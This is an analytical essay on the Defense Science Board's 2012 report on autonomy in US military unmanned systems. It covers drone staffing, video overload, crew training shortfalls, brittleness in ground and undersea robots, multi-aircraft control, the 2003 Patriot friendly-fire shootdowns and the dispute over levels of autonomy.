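# The 2012 Defense Science Board Report on Autonomy: What It Found About Unmanned Systems in Use

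## The report, its authors and its evidence

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) is a 125-page study of the US Department of Defense's (DoD) drones, ground robots and other crewless vehicles, and how much they could do without a person steering them. American forces had acquired thousands of these vehicles during the previous decade of war in Afghanistan and Iraq. The experts who wrote the report found that the machines were saving lives, but that drones required far more people than planners had expected, many designs handled unexpected situations poorly, and the department had done little to prepare for enemies with similar equipment, including China.

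### The task force and its assignment

The Defense Science Board was a committee of civilian experts that gave the Secretary of Defense independent advice on scientific and technical matters. According to *Defense Science Board* on Kris Yotam's wiki, it was created in 1956 as a result of the second Hoover Commission, a review of the organization of the federal government. The board set up temporary task forces to study individual subjects, and their conclusions did not bind the department. In January 2026 the War Department (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, announced the board's merger with the Defense Innovation Board, another advisory panel.

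The task force on autonomy began with a memorandum of 29 March 2010 from the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, the official in charge of buying weapons. The under secretary gave the members nine assignments. They were to judge which autonomous technologies were ready for use, look for missed opportunities in the armed services' plans, propose bolder applications, and work out the effects on training and personnel. They were also to consider how an adversary might benefit from autonomy and what new weaknesses it might create on the American side. The remaining assignments were to identify what testing such systems would need, what difficulties their rapid introduction would bring, and what "systemic barriers" they faced. Possible barriers listed in the memorandum included failures of imagination and the habit of operating uncrewed machines under rules made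 for crewed ones.

The assignment favored more autonomy. The under secretary opened the memorandum by suggesting that "unprecedented, perhaps unimagined, degrees of autonomy" were now within reach, and ended it by requesting a roadmap for realizing their battlefield potential as rapidly and efficiently as possible. The under secretary did not ask whether the armed forces needed more autonomy at all. The finding that they used too little was close to the answer the under secretary had invited, so its credibility depends on the reasons given for it, and the panel's agreement adds little.

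The group's chairs were Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, an engineering research organization. Four of the other ten members were university researchers: Adele Howe, Raymond Mooney, Kevin Parker and David Woods. Three worked for arms manufacturers: Ken Israel for Lockheed Martin, Alexis Livanos for Northrop Grumman and Robert Tenney for BAE Systems. Brent Appleby came from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, and James McCarthy from the Air Force Academy. John Nathman was an independent consultant. Israel, McCarthy and Nathman were retired generals or admirals.

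Several members therefore had employers with a stake in the subject. Northrop Grumman built the Global Hawk, one of the largest drones in service, and Draper had developed two of the software systems described in the task force's technology survey. But one of the task force's main recommendations was that the government own the autonomy software in its vehicles, including the source code, so that any contractor or laboratory could improve it without going back to the original developer. This went against the manufacturers' interests, so the panel was probably not writing for the big contractors' benefit.

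The task force stopped gathering information in October 2011, so its report describes the fleet as it was that year. Its chairs presented the conclusions in June 2012 in briefing slides, Murphy and Shields's *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (2012), and the board forwarded the finished text on 19 July. The public saw it around the start of September, when the Federation of American Scientists, in *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012), wrote that it had come out the week before.

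### What the task force meant by autonomy

An unmanned system is an air, ground, surface or undersea vehicle with no person aboard, whether a person steers it remotely or software does part of the work. The best-known drones of these wars, the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk, are remotely piloted aircraft. Crews on the ground operate them, and Air Force crews do so by satellite link from as far as 7,000 miles away.

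The Defense Science Board defined autonomy as a capability, or a set of capabilities, that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. The task force added a simpler working rule that any capability people delegate to the machine counts as autonomous. The members traced the engineering use of the word back to the fly-ball governor, a mechanical device that regulated steam engines, and they included software that draws up plans or sorts images without moving any vehicle. A drone that flies unaided from one map coordinate to the next has autonomy for that function, even if its crew does everything else by hand. Because autonomy in this sense belongs to functions and can change during a mission, the task force did not find the customary "levels of autonomy" useful, since those scales rank whole machines from full human to full computer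 control.

The definition also implies limits on what such a machine can do. The task force relied on Herbert Simon's principle of bounded rationality, by which the actions of a program or robot depend on the information it has, the time available for computing and the limits of its algorithms. The machine's designers decide in advance how independent it will be. The task force believed that some military leaders instead imagined computers making their own decisions and acting out of control, and that this fear was slowing adoption. It replied that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level", and that a machine is no more fully autonomous than a soldier, who also acts under orders.

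The phrase "at some level" is a weak safeguard because it sets no minimum for supervision, so a commander cannot tell from it how closely anyone will be watching. A drone that loses its radio link and flies home by itself is supervised during that flight only in the sense that somebody programmed the return. The task force was firmer about weapons. It called a "human in the loop" essential for critical decisions such as releasing them, but it wrote this in a passage about saving manpower and left it out of the definition. The definition was still in use after the task force ended. Bornstein (2015), in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*, put it almost word for word at the head of a Pentagon briefing on autonomy research.

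### How much the department had fielded

The task force put the number of deployed unmanned systems at 54 in 2001 and nearly 8,000 in 2011. Both figures come from the report's appendix on aircraft, so they presumably leave out ground robots. Most of the growth was in the two smallest size classes, the light, inexpensive drones that ground units use to scout nearby terrain. The almost 150-fold increase therefore doesn't measure the growth in Predators or Global Hawks, which were few by comparison and cost far more.

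The task force itself did not clearly separate the two groups. It wrote that the department had more than 8,000 unmanned systems and planned to buy 730 medium-sized and large drones over ten years, enlarging the inventory by 35 percent. Since 730 is only 9 percent of 8,000, the 35 percent must refer to a smaller group of about 2,100, probably the medium-sized and large aircraft alone.

Money gives a better sense of the proportions. The task force reproduced the spending plans in the President's 2011 budget for the fiscal years 2011 to 2015:

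| Domain | Research and testing ($ million) | Procurement ($ million) | Operation and maintenance ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air | 6,638 | 16,081 | 8,101 | 30,820 | 94% |
| Ground | 0 | 78 | 1,166 | 1,244 | 4% |
| Maritime | 254 | 365 | 22 | 641 | 2% |

The ground procurement figure here, $78.01 million, is the sum of the yearly entries. The printed total of $28.01 million is a misprint, and only the larger number matches the total for the domain. The printed maritime procurement total is also wrong, by about $1 million. Neither error affects the shares.

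Almost all the money for ground robots was for keeping existing ones running. Planned procurement fell to zero by 2015, and the plan listed no research spending in any year. The budget lines evidently left some research out, because the task force also described a DARPA program then under way on robotic arms and hands. Aircraft still dominated the budget so heavily that a general statement about "unmanned systems" in 2012 was, in spending terms, about drones.

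### The verdict and the explanation for it

The Defense Science Board judged that unmanned systems were significantly helping American operations worldwide, but that the Department of Defense was underusing autonomy. The task force thought these systems were most valuable for extending what people could do, rather than replacing them one for one. The machines could stay over an area longer than any pilot, enter places too dangerous for a soldier and, with good design, reduce their operators' mental load.

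The task force supported its claim that the systems saved lives by describing how they did so. Robots let bomb-disposal teams deal with roadside bombs from a safe distance. Drones watched convoy routes, often caught people planting bombs, and followed them when they left. Arming these drones removed the delay of handing a target over to another aircraft, and direct links between drone crews and ground units gave troops a live view of what lay ahead. All of this is believable, but the task force gave no casualty figures and did not compare units with and without the equipment. The evidence also came from operations in what Murphy and Shields, speaking in June 2012, called "relatively benign conditions", and the task force described unchallenged air superiority in the full text.

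The complaint that autonomy was underused is easier to check because it concerns particular functions, such as whether a given aircraft could land itself. Automatic takeoff and landing, waypoint navigation, route planning and automatic return to base after a loss of communications all worked already, but the services had adopted them on only some vehicles. The task force also found many current designs brittle, meaning that they worked as expected until conditions or missions changed, so it did not argue that more software would always help.

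The Defense Science Board attributed most of the problems to haste. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently needed protection from roadside bombs and constant surveillance from the air, so the Defense Department sent prototypes and half-developed systems to war. Spare parts were often missing. Nobody had settled how many people each system needed or how to maintain it, and the networks could not carry all the data the new sensors produced. The plans for using the equipment, which the military calls concepts of operation, were immature, and troops often first learned to use the machines in combat. Drone crews had no high-fidelity simulator to train on.

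Testing suffered in the same way. Before a weapon enters service, the Pentagon normally puts it through operational test and evaluation, a formal trial in realistic conditions. According to the task force, no unmanned, autonomous system had formally completed that step before its release to the field. Troops therefore carried out the first full trial of each system, on missions that depended on the result. Developers had run their own tests, however, and some systems may have completed the formal trial after they were already in use.

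The task force acknowledged that haste also had advantages. Senior officials had pushed equipment past the usual bureaucratic delays, and soldiers and crews then found uses for it that its designers had not foreseen. The military had run into similar problems when it rushed other kinds of advanced systems into combat.

Haste explains the missing spare parts, thin training and skipped tests well. It explains less well why the lack of preparation persisted, as the task force wrote, "through the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan", since ten years was enough time to order spare parts. It explains the design problems least well. The task force found that procurement programs concentrated on the vehicle and treated its software as an afterthought, that manufacturers kept control of the code, and that the services did not coordinate their research. Those were habits of the procurement system, and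 the end of the wars would not by itself correct them.

### What the findings rest on

The task force drew on briefings, site visits, published research and its members' experience. It listed 24 briefings, including six from manufacturers (Northrop Grumman, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Boeing, QinetiQ and General Dynamics) and one from AUVSI, the industry's trade association. Nearly all the others came from the armed services, their laboratories and Pentagon offices. Neither the Defense Intelligence Agency nor the CIA is on the list, although the under secretary had asked for a review of available intelligence on adversaries where possible. The task force did not publish a list of the sites it visited.

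The report described one piece of fieldwork. An unnamed member completed a combat tour in Afghanistan in 2009 for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, an Army office that collects lessons from operations. The member studied how units in the east of the country cleared roads of bombs. This fieldwork is the most direct evidence in the study because it included interviews with soldiers who used the robots, but it covers one kind of mission in one region, and the number of interviews is unknown.

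The report gives much more support for its claims about technology than for its claims about operations. The chapter on technology has about forty footnotes, most of them to research papers and books. Woods, a specialist in how people work with automated systems, was an author or editor of about twenty of the roughly one hundred works in the bibliography, so some of the evidence on human-machine design came from a member of the task force. The appendix on aircraft, which contains the fleet figures, has only one footnote, which cites the trade association's magazine for a remark about the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. The task force gave no source for the growth from 54 systems to nearly 8,000. It also gave no source for its statement that most unmanned systems now had an accident rate like that of crewed aircraft, and it did not say what the rate was.

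Such numbers are best read as what well-placed insiders believed in 2011. The qualitative findings deserve more confidence, especially the unflattering ones, because the services and manufacturers who supplied most of the briefings had little reason to exaggerate missing training, skipped tests or awkward designs.

The first press reports treated the study mainly as a call to trust robots more. Erwin, in *Expert advice to Pentagon*, wrote that "timidity and misconceptions" were holding back technological progress. Goldsmith (2012), in *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems*, passed on a news story by Spencer Ackerman about operators' distrust of their machines and the rush to deploy them. The Federation of American Scientists gave more space to the warnings, including those about brittle designs and more video than analysts could keep up with.

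## Predator and Global Hawk: the people behind each patrol

The task force's most concrete complaint about drones in use was that a single combat air patrol commonly had 170 people supporting it. A combat air patrol, or orbit, watches one area around the clock and generally takes four aircraft, three near the war and one at home for training. The Defense Science Board put the number of Air Force patrols at 57, which at 170 people each comes to about 9,700. General Philip Breedlove, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, called drones the service's "No. 1 manning problem" in a 2011 newspaper story that Truthout reprinted.

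### Who keeps a patrol going

A Predator or Reaper patrol begins at an airfield in the region of the war, where a launch and recovery team services the aircraft. One of the team's pilots controls the takeoff from the ground, in direct line of sight of the aircraft. A mission control crew in the United States, often at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, then takes over by satellite. The pilot flies, the sensor operator points the cameras where the commander on the ground wants them, and a mission coordinator makes sure neither misses an important message. The video also goes to the Distributed Common Ground System, an Air Force network of about a dozen analysis sites around the world. When the aircraft returns, the launch team lands it.

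Menthe, Cordova, Rhodes and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that works for the Air Force, listed the jobs in *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012):

| Team | Pilots and sensor operators | Maintainers | Analysts | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch and recovery | 6 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| Mission control | 20 | 8 | 0 | 21 | 49 |
| Processing and exploitation | 0 | 14 | 53 | 17 | 84 |
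| All | 26 | 75 | 53 | 38 | 192 |

These numbers include cover for several shifts a day, leave and illness, so the number of people at work at any one time is much smaller. RAND called 192 a maximum. Patrols that share a base also share staff, and an extra patrol from the same airfield can operate with half as many launch maintainers, or fewer. The total of 9,700 is therefore a rough estimate. The Air Force estimated that about 4,750 people processed and analyzed data from its remotely piloted aircraft in fiscal year 2011, which suggests that the total is roughly the right size. But 57 patrols with 84 such people each also come to almost 4,800, so the Air Force may have reached its estimate by the same multiplication.

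The task force published its own staffing chart, and Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems* reported the main numbers. A Predator patrol required 76 maintainers and 52 people in exploitation, the work of turning raw video and other sensor data into usable information. Both numbers differ from RAND's by at most one, so they probably come from the same Air Force data. The larger Global Hawk required 108 maintainers and 96 people in exploitation. For both aircraft, pilots and sensor operators made up less than 15 percent of the staff.

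The Global Hawk numbers are less certain. The story Truthout reprinted gave a total of 300 people. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine, for *Apples and Oranges*, that the total was about 260, including some 160 imagery analysts, or more than 60 percent. The chart's 96 people would be about a third of 300. The two analyst counts may come from different years or use different definitions of "analyst."

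The newspaper story also compared the 168 people needed for a Predator with the fewer than 100 needed for an F-16 fighter mission, and concluded that unmanned aircraft need more people than crewed ones. The comparison is uneven because the Predator figure covers 24 hours in the air, and keeping F-16s over one place for a whole day would take several missions.

### Why the numbers grew

According to the Defense Science Board, the original plans assumed about 20 orbits for reconnaissance and finding targets. Commanders came to want 85, with continuous coverage from several sensors at once. The aircraft were fielded in a hurry, and their developers had given little thought to which tasks software could take over. The aircraft often proved brittle when crews used them in new ways, and the usual response was to add people to work around the limits.

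The Air Force flew fewer than the 85 orbits demanded. Daily patrols rose from five in 2004 to 65 in 2014, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Balancing Act* recounts that Air Force Secretary Michael Donley told reporters why the ceiling was 65. Budgets were tightening, and the sensors were already collecting far more than analysts could exploit, so he saw no sense in buying more sensors. The service could still surge to 85 with enough analysts, crews and bandwidth.

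More orbits explain why the Air Force needed more people in total, but not why each patrol took 170. Sharing staff between patrols should have lowered that number. The task force gave no staffing figures from before and after the missions changed, which it would have needed to show that brittle machines had raised the number per patrol.

The video team, however, had not grown since the Air Force's 1996 plan for the Predator, which called for a supervisor and up to seven imagery analysts on each shift. RAND found that by 2012 the official video crew was seven people, and that the larger sites typically used three or four. Other work may have grown, since 23 of the 53 analysts on a patrol dealt with intercepted signals rather than video. But much of the 170-person total comes from staffing three separate locations around the clock, which better software would not have changed.

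### More video than people could watch

A contract analyst at Hurlburt Field in Florida, whom the Bureau of Investigative Journalism called John, said that three or four people in the unit handled each feed. One watched the video, a "screener" decided what to type into a chat channel that the drone crew could read, and a third checked the images against other data. Shifts lasted 12 hours. Analysts told the Bureau that they spent 80 to 85 percent of their time on long watches in which very little happened. They still had to concentrate, because a message that hinted at hostile behavior was hard to take back once the crew had read it.

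The Defense Science Board reported that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes imagery for the government, was storing more than 25 million minutes of video. That is nearly 48 years of footage, though 57 patrols filming without a break would produce it in ten months.

The task force also wrote that the increase in Predator data had required 30 percent more analysts, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. It gave no source for either number. A low share is not in itself a failure, since most of the footage showed nothing a soldier needed. The task force had no figure for how often troops lacked important information that a drone had recorded, which would be more useful to know.

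The report's most alarming figures were 19 analysts for each orbit in 2011 and up to 2,000 with the new wide-area sensors. It was probably repeating them, because General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had given both at an intelligence conference in November 2010, according to The Washington Times (2010).

The figure of 19 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The task force wrote elsewhere that exploitation took about a third of the staff, and its chart shows 52 people out of 170, or 31 percent, whereas 19 would be 11 percent. Perhaps 19 was the number on duty at once, but then 52 people would have to fill 19 posts for all 168 hours of the week, which is 61 hours each with no leave. Nineteen also doesn't match the official video crew of seven.

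One calculation comes close to the number. RAND allowed 30 people to fill the seven video posts around the clock, and at that ratio the 84 people in processing and exploitation could keep about 20 on duty at a time. But the 84 include technicians and support staff, while Cartwright and the task force both spoke of analysts, so the number remains unexplained.

The figure of 2,000 analysts is easier to reconstruct. The Predator's ordinary camera has such a narrow view that people compare it to looking through a soda straw. Gorgon Stare, a sensor the Air Force began deploying on the Reaper in 2011, covers several square kilometers at two frames a second and can send out ten or more separate views. ARGUS, a more powerful system then in development, had a 1.8-gigapixel camera and could supply 65 views. Assigning each of those views the 30 video analysts of an ordinary patrol would require 1,950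 analysts.

The same calculation for ten Gorgon Stare views gives only 300 people. The figure of 2,000 therefore fits only ARGUS, and it seems to count the staff for every shift and to assume that each view needs a full team. RAND rejected that assumption. It applied it to the growth in views expected through 2015, got 117,000 people, a third of the active-duty Air Force, and dismissed the result as a fictitious "scare number". RAND proposed that each crew of analysts cover an area instead of a single aircraft, and call on a shared pool of analysts when something happened. This might reduce the number of people needed without any new autonomy.

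### The savings the task force expected

The Defense Science Board expected software to take work off almost everyone behind a patrol, though it warned against the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can replace a person and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Its boldest estimate was that automating takeoff and landing could save 30 percent of the cost of operating the Predator. According to RAND, neither the Air Force's Predators nor its Reapers could take off or land automatically at the time.

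The staffing numbers do not support a saving of that size. The launch and recovery team makes up 31 percent of the 192 people on RAND's list, which may be where the estimate came from. But 53 of the team's 59 members are maintainers, and an aircraft that lands itself still needs fuel and repairs. The team's pilots and sensor operators make up only 3 percent of the 192. Fewer accidents and shorter training would add to the saving, though the task force did not estimate how much. The Air Force later added automatic takeoff and landing to the Reaper.

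Maintainers were the largest group in the task force's chart, so reducing their number could save the most staff. The task force proposed software to monitor the condition of onboard equipment, which it thought would improve reliability and reduce the maintenance staff, though it did not estimate by how much. In its appendix on aircraft, however, it expected automation to shrink the crews while the number of people maintaining the vehicles was "likely to increase". A Predator patrol had 76 maintainers and at most about 25 pilots and sensor operators, so a one-third increase in maintainers would cancel the saving from removing the entire flight crew. The task force also proposed having one operator supervise several Predators, but this carried its own risks and could only reduce the same small group of pilots and sensor operators.

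The small drones that ground units carry looked like an easier case. Each one often took two soldiers, one flying it and the other watching the video. The task force wanted a single part-time operator to manage several. The operator would name an area and a type of object to find, and software would plan the flight and alert the operator when it found one. According to the task force, an ordinary laptop could already run such programs. That claim is convincing for flight planning but less so for the alerts, because the task force also listed machine perception among the fields that still needed research.

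The promise for analysts of the large drones was more capacity rather than staff cuts. Giving each analyst more screens would not have worked. RAND reviewed British experiments from the early 1970s in which volunteers watched staged film of suspicious behavior around a prison. They caught every incident with one screen, about 84 percent with four or nine, and 64 percent or less with 16. RAND concluded that any feed that needed live monitoring still needed one person watching it, and that target recognition software was not yet ready to take over.

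In 2010, an engineer at the Harris Corporation, a defense contractor, told The Washington Times that computers would be able to sort such video within three years. It took longer than that, and the Pentagon only started Project Maven, which builds software to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage, in April 2017. The work has since spread well beyond video, and Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines many kinds of intelligence for commanders. Such software can shorten the search through empty footage, which was most of the work John and the other analysts did. But someone must still judge whether a man is holding a weapon or a spade, so a patrol does not necessarily need fewer analysts. They may just get through more video, as the task force had predicted.

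### Training and the shortage of crews

The Air Force took ten months to train a Predator crew member and the Army took three, according to the Defense Science Board, which wanted the two approaches reconciled. The board did not compare how well the graduates flew, so the gap alone does not show that the Air Force's training was longer than necessary. The jobs also differed, since the Army preferred to control its drones from the scene and the Air Force preferred to control them from far away.

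Later audits found that many Army and Air Force drone pilots had not completed their required training. In *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, corroborated an Army review of fiscal year 2014 and reported that most pilots in certain Army drone units had not completed fundamental training tasks. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in a sample of records from seven Air Force units, only 35 percent of pilots had completed the training for all their missions.

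The Air Force's trouble came largely from a shortage of pilots. In 2008 the service set the number of pilots that some units needed, but it left out part of their work. GAO's *Air Force* (2014) reported that the number had still not been corrected. *Air Force Criticized for Mismanaging Drone Program* (2014) says the service estimated that it needed about 10 operators for a 24-hour mission and up to 1,650 pilots and support personnel for 65 patrols. The second estimate works out to up to about 25 people per patrol, close to the 26 pilots and sensor operators on RAND's list, so the figure of 10 probably counts only pilots.

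The shortage perpetuated itself because 40 percent of the instructors were also flying real missions, which left them less time to train their replacements. General Larry Spencer, Breedlove's successor as vice chief of staff, said that the Air Force had been flying 65 patrols with the resources for 55, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2015 the service was producing 180 drone pilots a year and needed 300. Defense Secretary Ash Carter cut the patrols from 65 to 60 to ease the strain, the magazine reported.

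GAO found that the Air Force's requirement for drone pilots grew by 76 percent from fiscal year 2013 to 2019, while its requirement for fighter pilots stayed about the same. In 2020 the service was short of 332 drone pilots, or 20 percent, according to Shephard Media's *USAF RPA training falls short*. It had lengthened its training program from 49 days to 83 but still calculated how many instructors it needed from the 49-day version. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* recommended that the Air Force measure its progress toward having enough crews to give them regular time away from combat missions.

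The Air Force later told GAO that it had staffed the drone pilot career at over 100 percent since 2022, and documents from 2024 show that it no longer borrows pilots from crewed aircraft. Drone pilots also accept bonuses for staying in the service more often than other pilots do, which the Air Force treats as a sign that their quality of life has improved. But it gave GAO no evidence on workload, and the pilot staffing figures don't cover the maintainers and analysts, who made up most of the 170 people.

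## Ground robots, undersea vehicles and multi-aircraft control: where autonomy fell short

The task force saw the 170 people behind each drone patrol partly as a symptom of brittleness, which it traced to the way engineers write software. An algorithm can find the best action only in situations that its designers understood and modeled completely. Tuning it to those situations makes its results more precise there but can leave it less able to adapt to others. Efficient planning software saves computing time by assuming that events will go as expected, but this assumption can keep it from detecting that its plan no longer fits. Commanders add to the problem when they push a new capability to its limits, which uses up its margin for handling surprises.

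This explanation is plausible, but the task force could not say how brittle any system was, and it listed a formal measure of brittleness among the things designers still needed. Its cases also include problems that better software would not have fixed, such as weak batteries and restrictive equipment rules.

### Robots on the ground

Ground robots had less autonomy than drones, mainly because rough terrain is harder to cross than open air. Those in Iraq and Afghanistan were mostly remote-controlled machines, or robotic arms that soldiers worked from armored vehicles. Insurgents often hid bombs in drainage culverts under roads and could keep a robot out by dropping a cement block in front of the opening. A photograph in the Defense Science Board's report shows a technician in a protective suit going to inspect a blocked culvert.

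The task force drew the lesson that the block cost far less than the technical advance a robot would need to get past it. The weakness was in the robot's hardware, which could not cope once the enemy changed the culvert. A person was steering the robot, so the case is a poor example of brittle software.

Soldiers had good reasons not to adapt the robots themselves. In 2009, junior sergeants on road-clearing teams in eastern Afghanistan explained that the Army had not authorized modifications, and that whoever had signed for a robot might have to pay for any damage. A failed experiment could also leave the team without its robot, and no field service team was in the area to help. The task force admired the troops' ingenuity, but here the Army's rules discouraged it, which was probably the cheapest problem to fix in this part of the study.

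Robots that steered themselves had a problem closer to the task force's idea of brittleness. They relied mainly on sensors that measure the distance to nearby surfaces, often with lasers. Such sensors quickly detect something ahead, but they cannot distinguish a bush the robot can drive over from a rock that would damage it or tall weeds that hide a drop into a creek bed. A DARPA program had made progress on the problem for large vehicles. The task force thought the Pentagon put too much effort into new sensors and too little into software for interpreting existing ones. It cited Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for video games that succeeded by combining a noisy sensor with refined versions of decades-old methods.

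DARPA's contests for driverless vehicles showed how far such software had advanced. Vehicles in the first, the Grand Challenge, crossed irregular but static desert terrain, while those in the later Urban Challenge drove among moving cars on city streets with a predictable layout. The leading teams in both relied heavily on machine learning. A battlefield combines the difficulties of the two contests, since maps give little guidance and some of the people moving around are hostile. The task force listed learning methods for such environments as a challenge for future research.

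### Vehicles under water

The Defense Science Board found the same limitation in the Navy's undersea vehicles. Their software was adequate for settings that were unstructured but static, or structured but changing, but not for those that were both unstructured and changing. It relied heavily on preprogrammed plans, and engineers usually tailored it to one kind of mission and environment.

Brittle software is a bigger problem under water because people can do less to compensate for it. A Predator crew can take over by satellite when something unexpected happens, but communication through seawater is too limited for close supervision. Data from undersea vehicles was usually processed only after the vehicles were recovered. That delay is acceptable for mapping the seabed, but not for warning a fleet about an approaching submarine.

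The Navy's plans went far beyond this. The Chief of Naval Operations wanted undersea vehicles by 2020 that could carry out missions of 30 to 70 days. The Office of Naval Research began a four-year program in fiscal year 2012 to develop large vehicles that could survive in coastal waters for 70 days or more without human help. These vehicles would have to avoid ships and obstacles, judge what nearby vessels intended to do, and get out of fishing nets.

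Better software alone could not make 70-day missions possible. The task force wrote that such missions would need energy sources with five to ten times the energy density of the best available. If endurance rises in proportion to stored energy, the vehicles of the time could have managed only about one to two weeks.

The task force was less consistent about the software. It called the planning algorithms "reasonably mature" and identified poor perception as a key limit, since a good plan is of little use to a vehicle that misreads its surroundings. It also reported that maritime specialists firmly believed most near-term missions needed no further work on autonomy. This fits its complaint about changing, unstructured waters only if those missions were mostly the easier ones.

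### One operator, several aircraft

The task force hoped one person could supervise several aircraft, and it thought existing technology could allow this for many missions, or at least long parts of them. In a demonstration for DARPA's unmanned combat aircraft program, a single operator had controlled four vehicles, but under nominal conditions, meaning that everything worked and nothing changed suddenly. The program had not explored what would happen if an aircraft had a serious failure. Most unmanned systems still needed at least two people per vehicle.

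The Defense Science Board called it a fallacy to compare a drone operator to an air traffic controller. Supporters of multi-aircraft control had made the comparison because a controller can safely manage many planes at once. But every airliner on a controller's screen has a pilot aboard to deal with any failure, so the controller never has to fly the plane. When a drone fails, its operator must go from watching dots on a screen to flying an aircraft that may be damaged in some unknown way.

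Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Someone busy with one task must suddenly diagnose and correct a fault in another, and the more absorbed they are in the first task, the worse they respond. Extra aircraft make the problem harder because an operator with four should meet failures about four times as often as an operator with one, and the other three aircraft may go unattended during each failure.

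More reliable aircraft would fail less often, but their operators might handle the remaining failures worse. Mica Endsley, who studies how well operators understand what is happening around them, called this an "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed.

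The task force's argument is weaker where an aircraft can recover without human help. Some drones already flew home by themselves after losing their radio link, and a DARPA program had demonstrated a scaled-down F-18 that adapted to the loss of a wing. A squadron could also keep spare pilots ready to take over aircraft in trouble, though this would reduce the staff savings.

### Trust and the Patriot shootdowns

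The task force usually described operators as trusting autonomous systems too little, and it recommended training to build trust. However, its most serious example, friendly-fire deaths, involved too much trust. It wrote that these deaths were among the new kinds of failure that more autonomous systems had produced. One of its two sources for this was Hawley and Mares's *Human Performance Challenges for the Future Force*, a chapter about Patriot, the Army's main air and missile defense system.

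A crew operates Patriot from a control station on the ground, so it is not an unmanned system in the sense used for drones, but it is highly autonomous. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). Nine of the engagements were successful shots at ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns at the request of an Army general. Friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of the targets engaged, which shocked the Army. That figure does not measure how often Patriot misidentified friendly aircraft, which would also depend on how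 many it tracked without firing.

Hawley (2017) recounts in *Patriot Wars* that the second shootdown happened even though commanders had put their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode without firing. Radar interference created a false missile track. An officer then ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and either did not know or did not remember that a ready launcher would fire at once in automatic mode. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker found the F-18. In the 2007 account, Hawley wrote instead that the system had misclassified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile.

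Hawley called Patriot's automatic firing logic "brittle", and the logic's history fits the task force's explanation better than the robot or undersea cases do. A contractor's engineer told him it came from Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error in a nuclear war. The Army then used the logic at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where targets were harder to identify and mistakes could kill its allies.

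Software was only part of the cause. Hawley blamed "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate some functions and leave the rest to people without checking whether people can do them. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified targets, but the crews' training left this out. The training was mostly rote drills, and the crews learned to trust the system without question.

Hawley's team recommended more effective human control and better-trained crews. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, a Defense Science Board report on Patriot later backed both recommendations. So the board called for more human involvement in Patriot in 2004, eight years before it called for more autonomy in unmanned systems. The two positions are compatible because the machines and missions differed. But the Patriot case suggests that training should not aim to build trust,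 because crews should trust a system only as far as its performance justifies. The 2012 task force did list over-trust as a warning sign and wanted displays that made the reasons for a machine's decisions clearer. The Pentagon research group in Bornstein's 2015 briefing chose a better goal, "calibrated trust".

Hawley wrote that by 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong and was teaching crews to question its classifications, but had not substantially lengthened their training. He had come to doubt that people could reliably supervise such a system at all. Much of the public account comes from Hawley, who had warned against the automatic mode in 1992 and may have had reason to stress that he was right. But the Army's own board of inquiry also criticized the crews' training. Hoffman, Hawley and Bradshaw used the shootdowns to illustrate common misconceptions about automation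 in *Myths of Automation, Part 2* (2014), and cautioned that they were not an isolated case.

### The dispute over levels of autonomy

The Defense Science Board blamed poor designs on how the Defense Department thought about autonomy. Developers treated it as a component of the vehicle, although its value depends on the mission, the surroundings and the people using it. They also believed the "substitution myth", the idea that a machine can simply replace a person, and so overlooked the work that a machine creates for the people who must monitor it, coordinate it with other units and step in when it fails. The task force objected most strongly to levels of autonomy, which the armed services had spent much time and money defining.

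The idea goes back to a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. Such scales run from full human control to full computer control, with stages in between where the computer suggests actions or carries them out unless someone objects. Patriot's two firing modes would be at different levels on such a scale. The task force argued that Sheridan had meant the scale as a vocabulary for describing what was happening at a given moment, and that military planners had turned it into a series of steps for machines to advance through.

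The ladder of autonomy levels fits real missions badly, because a drone that steers itself while its crew does everything else is at several levels at once. The task force also thought that aiming for a higher level made programmers focus on the computer rather than on the tools that let operators check what it is doing. Sheridan made a similar point in 2018, when he explained that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020).

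These are good reasons not to give a whole vehicle a single level. The task force also claimed that roadmaps based on levels led to brittle designs, but this claim has less support because the task force did not trace any particular failure to such a roadmap. The report still uses the language of levels in its own chapter on testing, which discusses what must change "as the level of autonomy increases".

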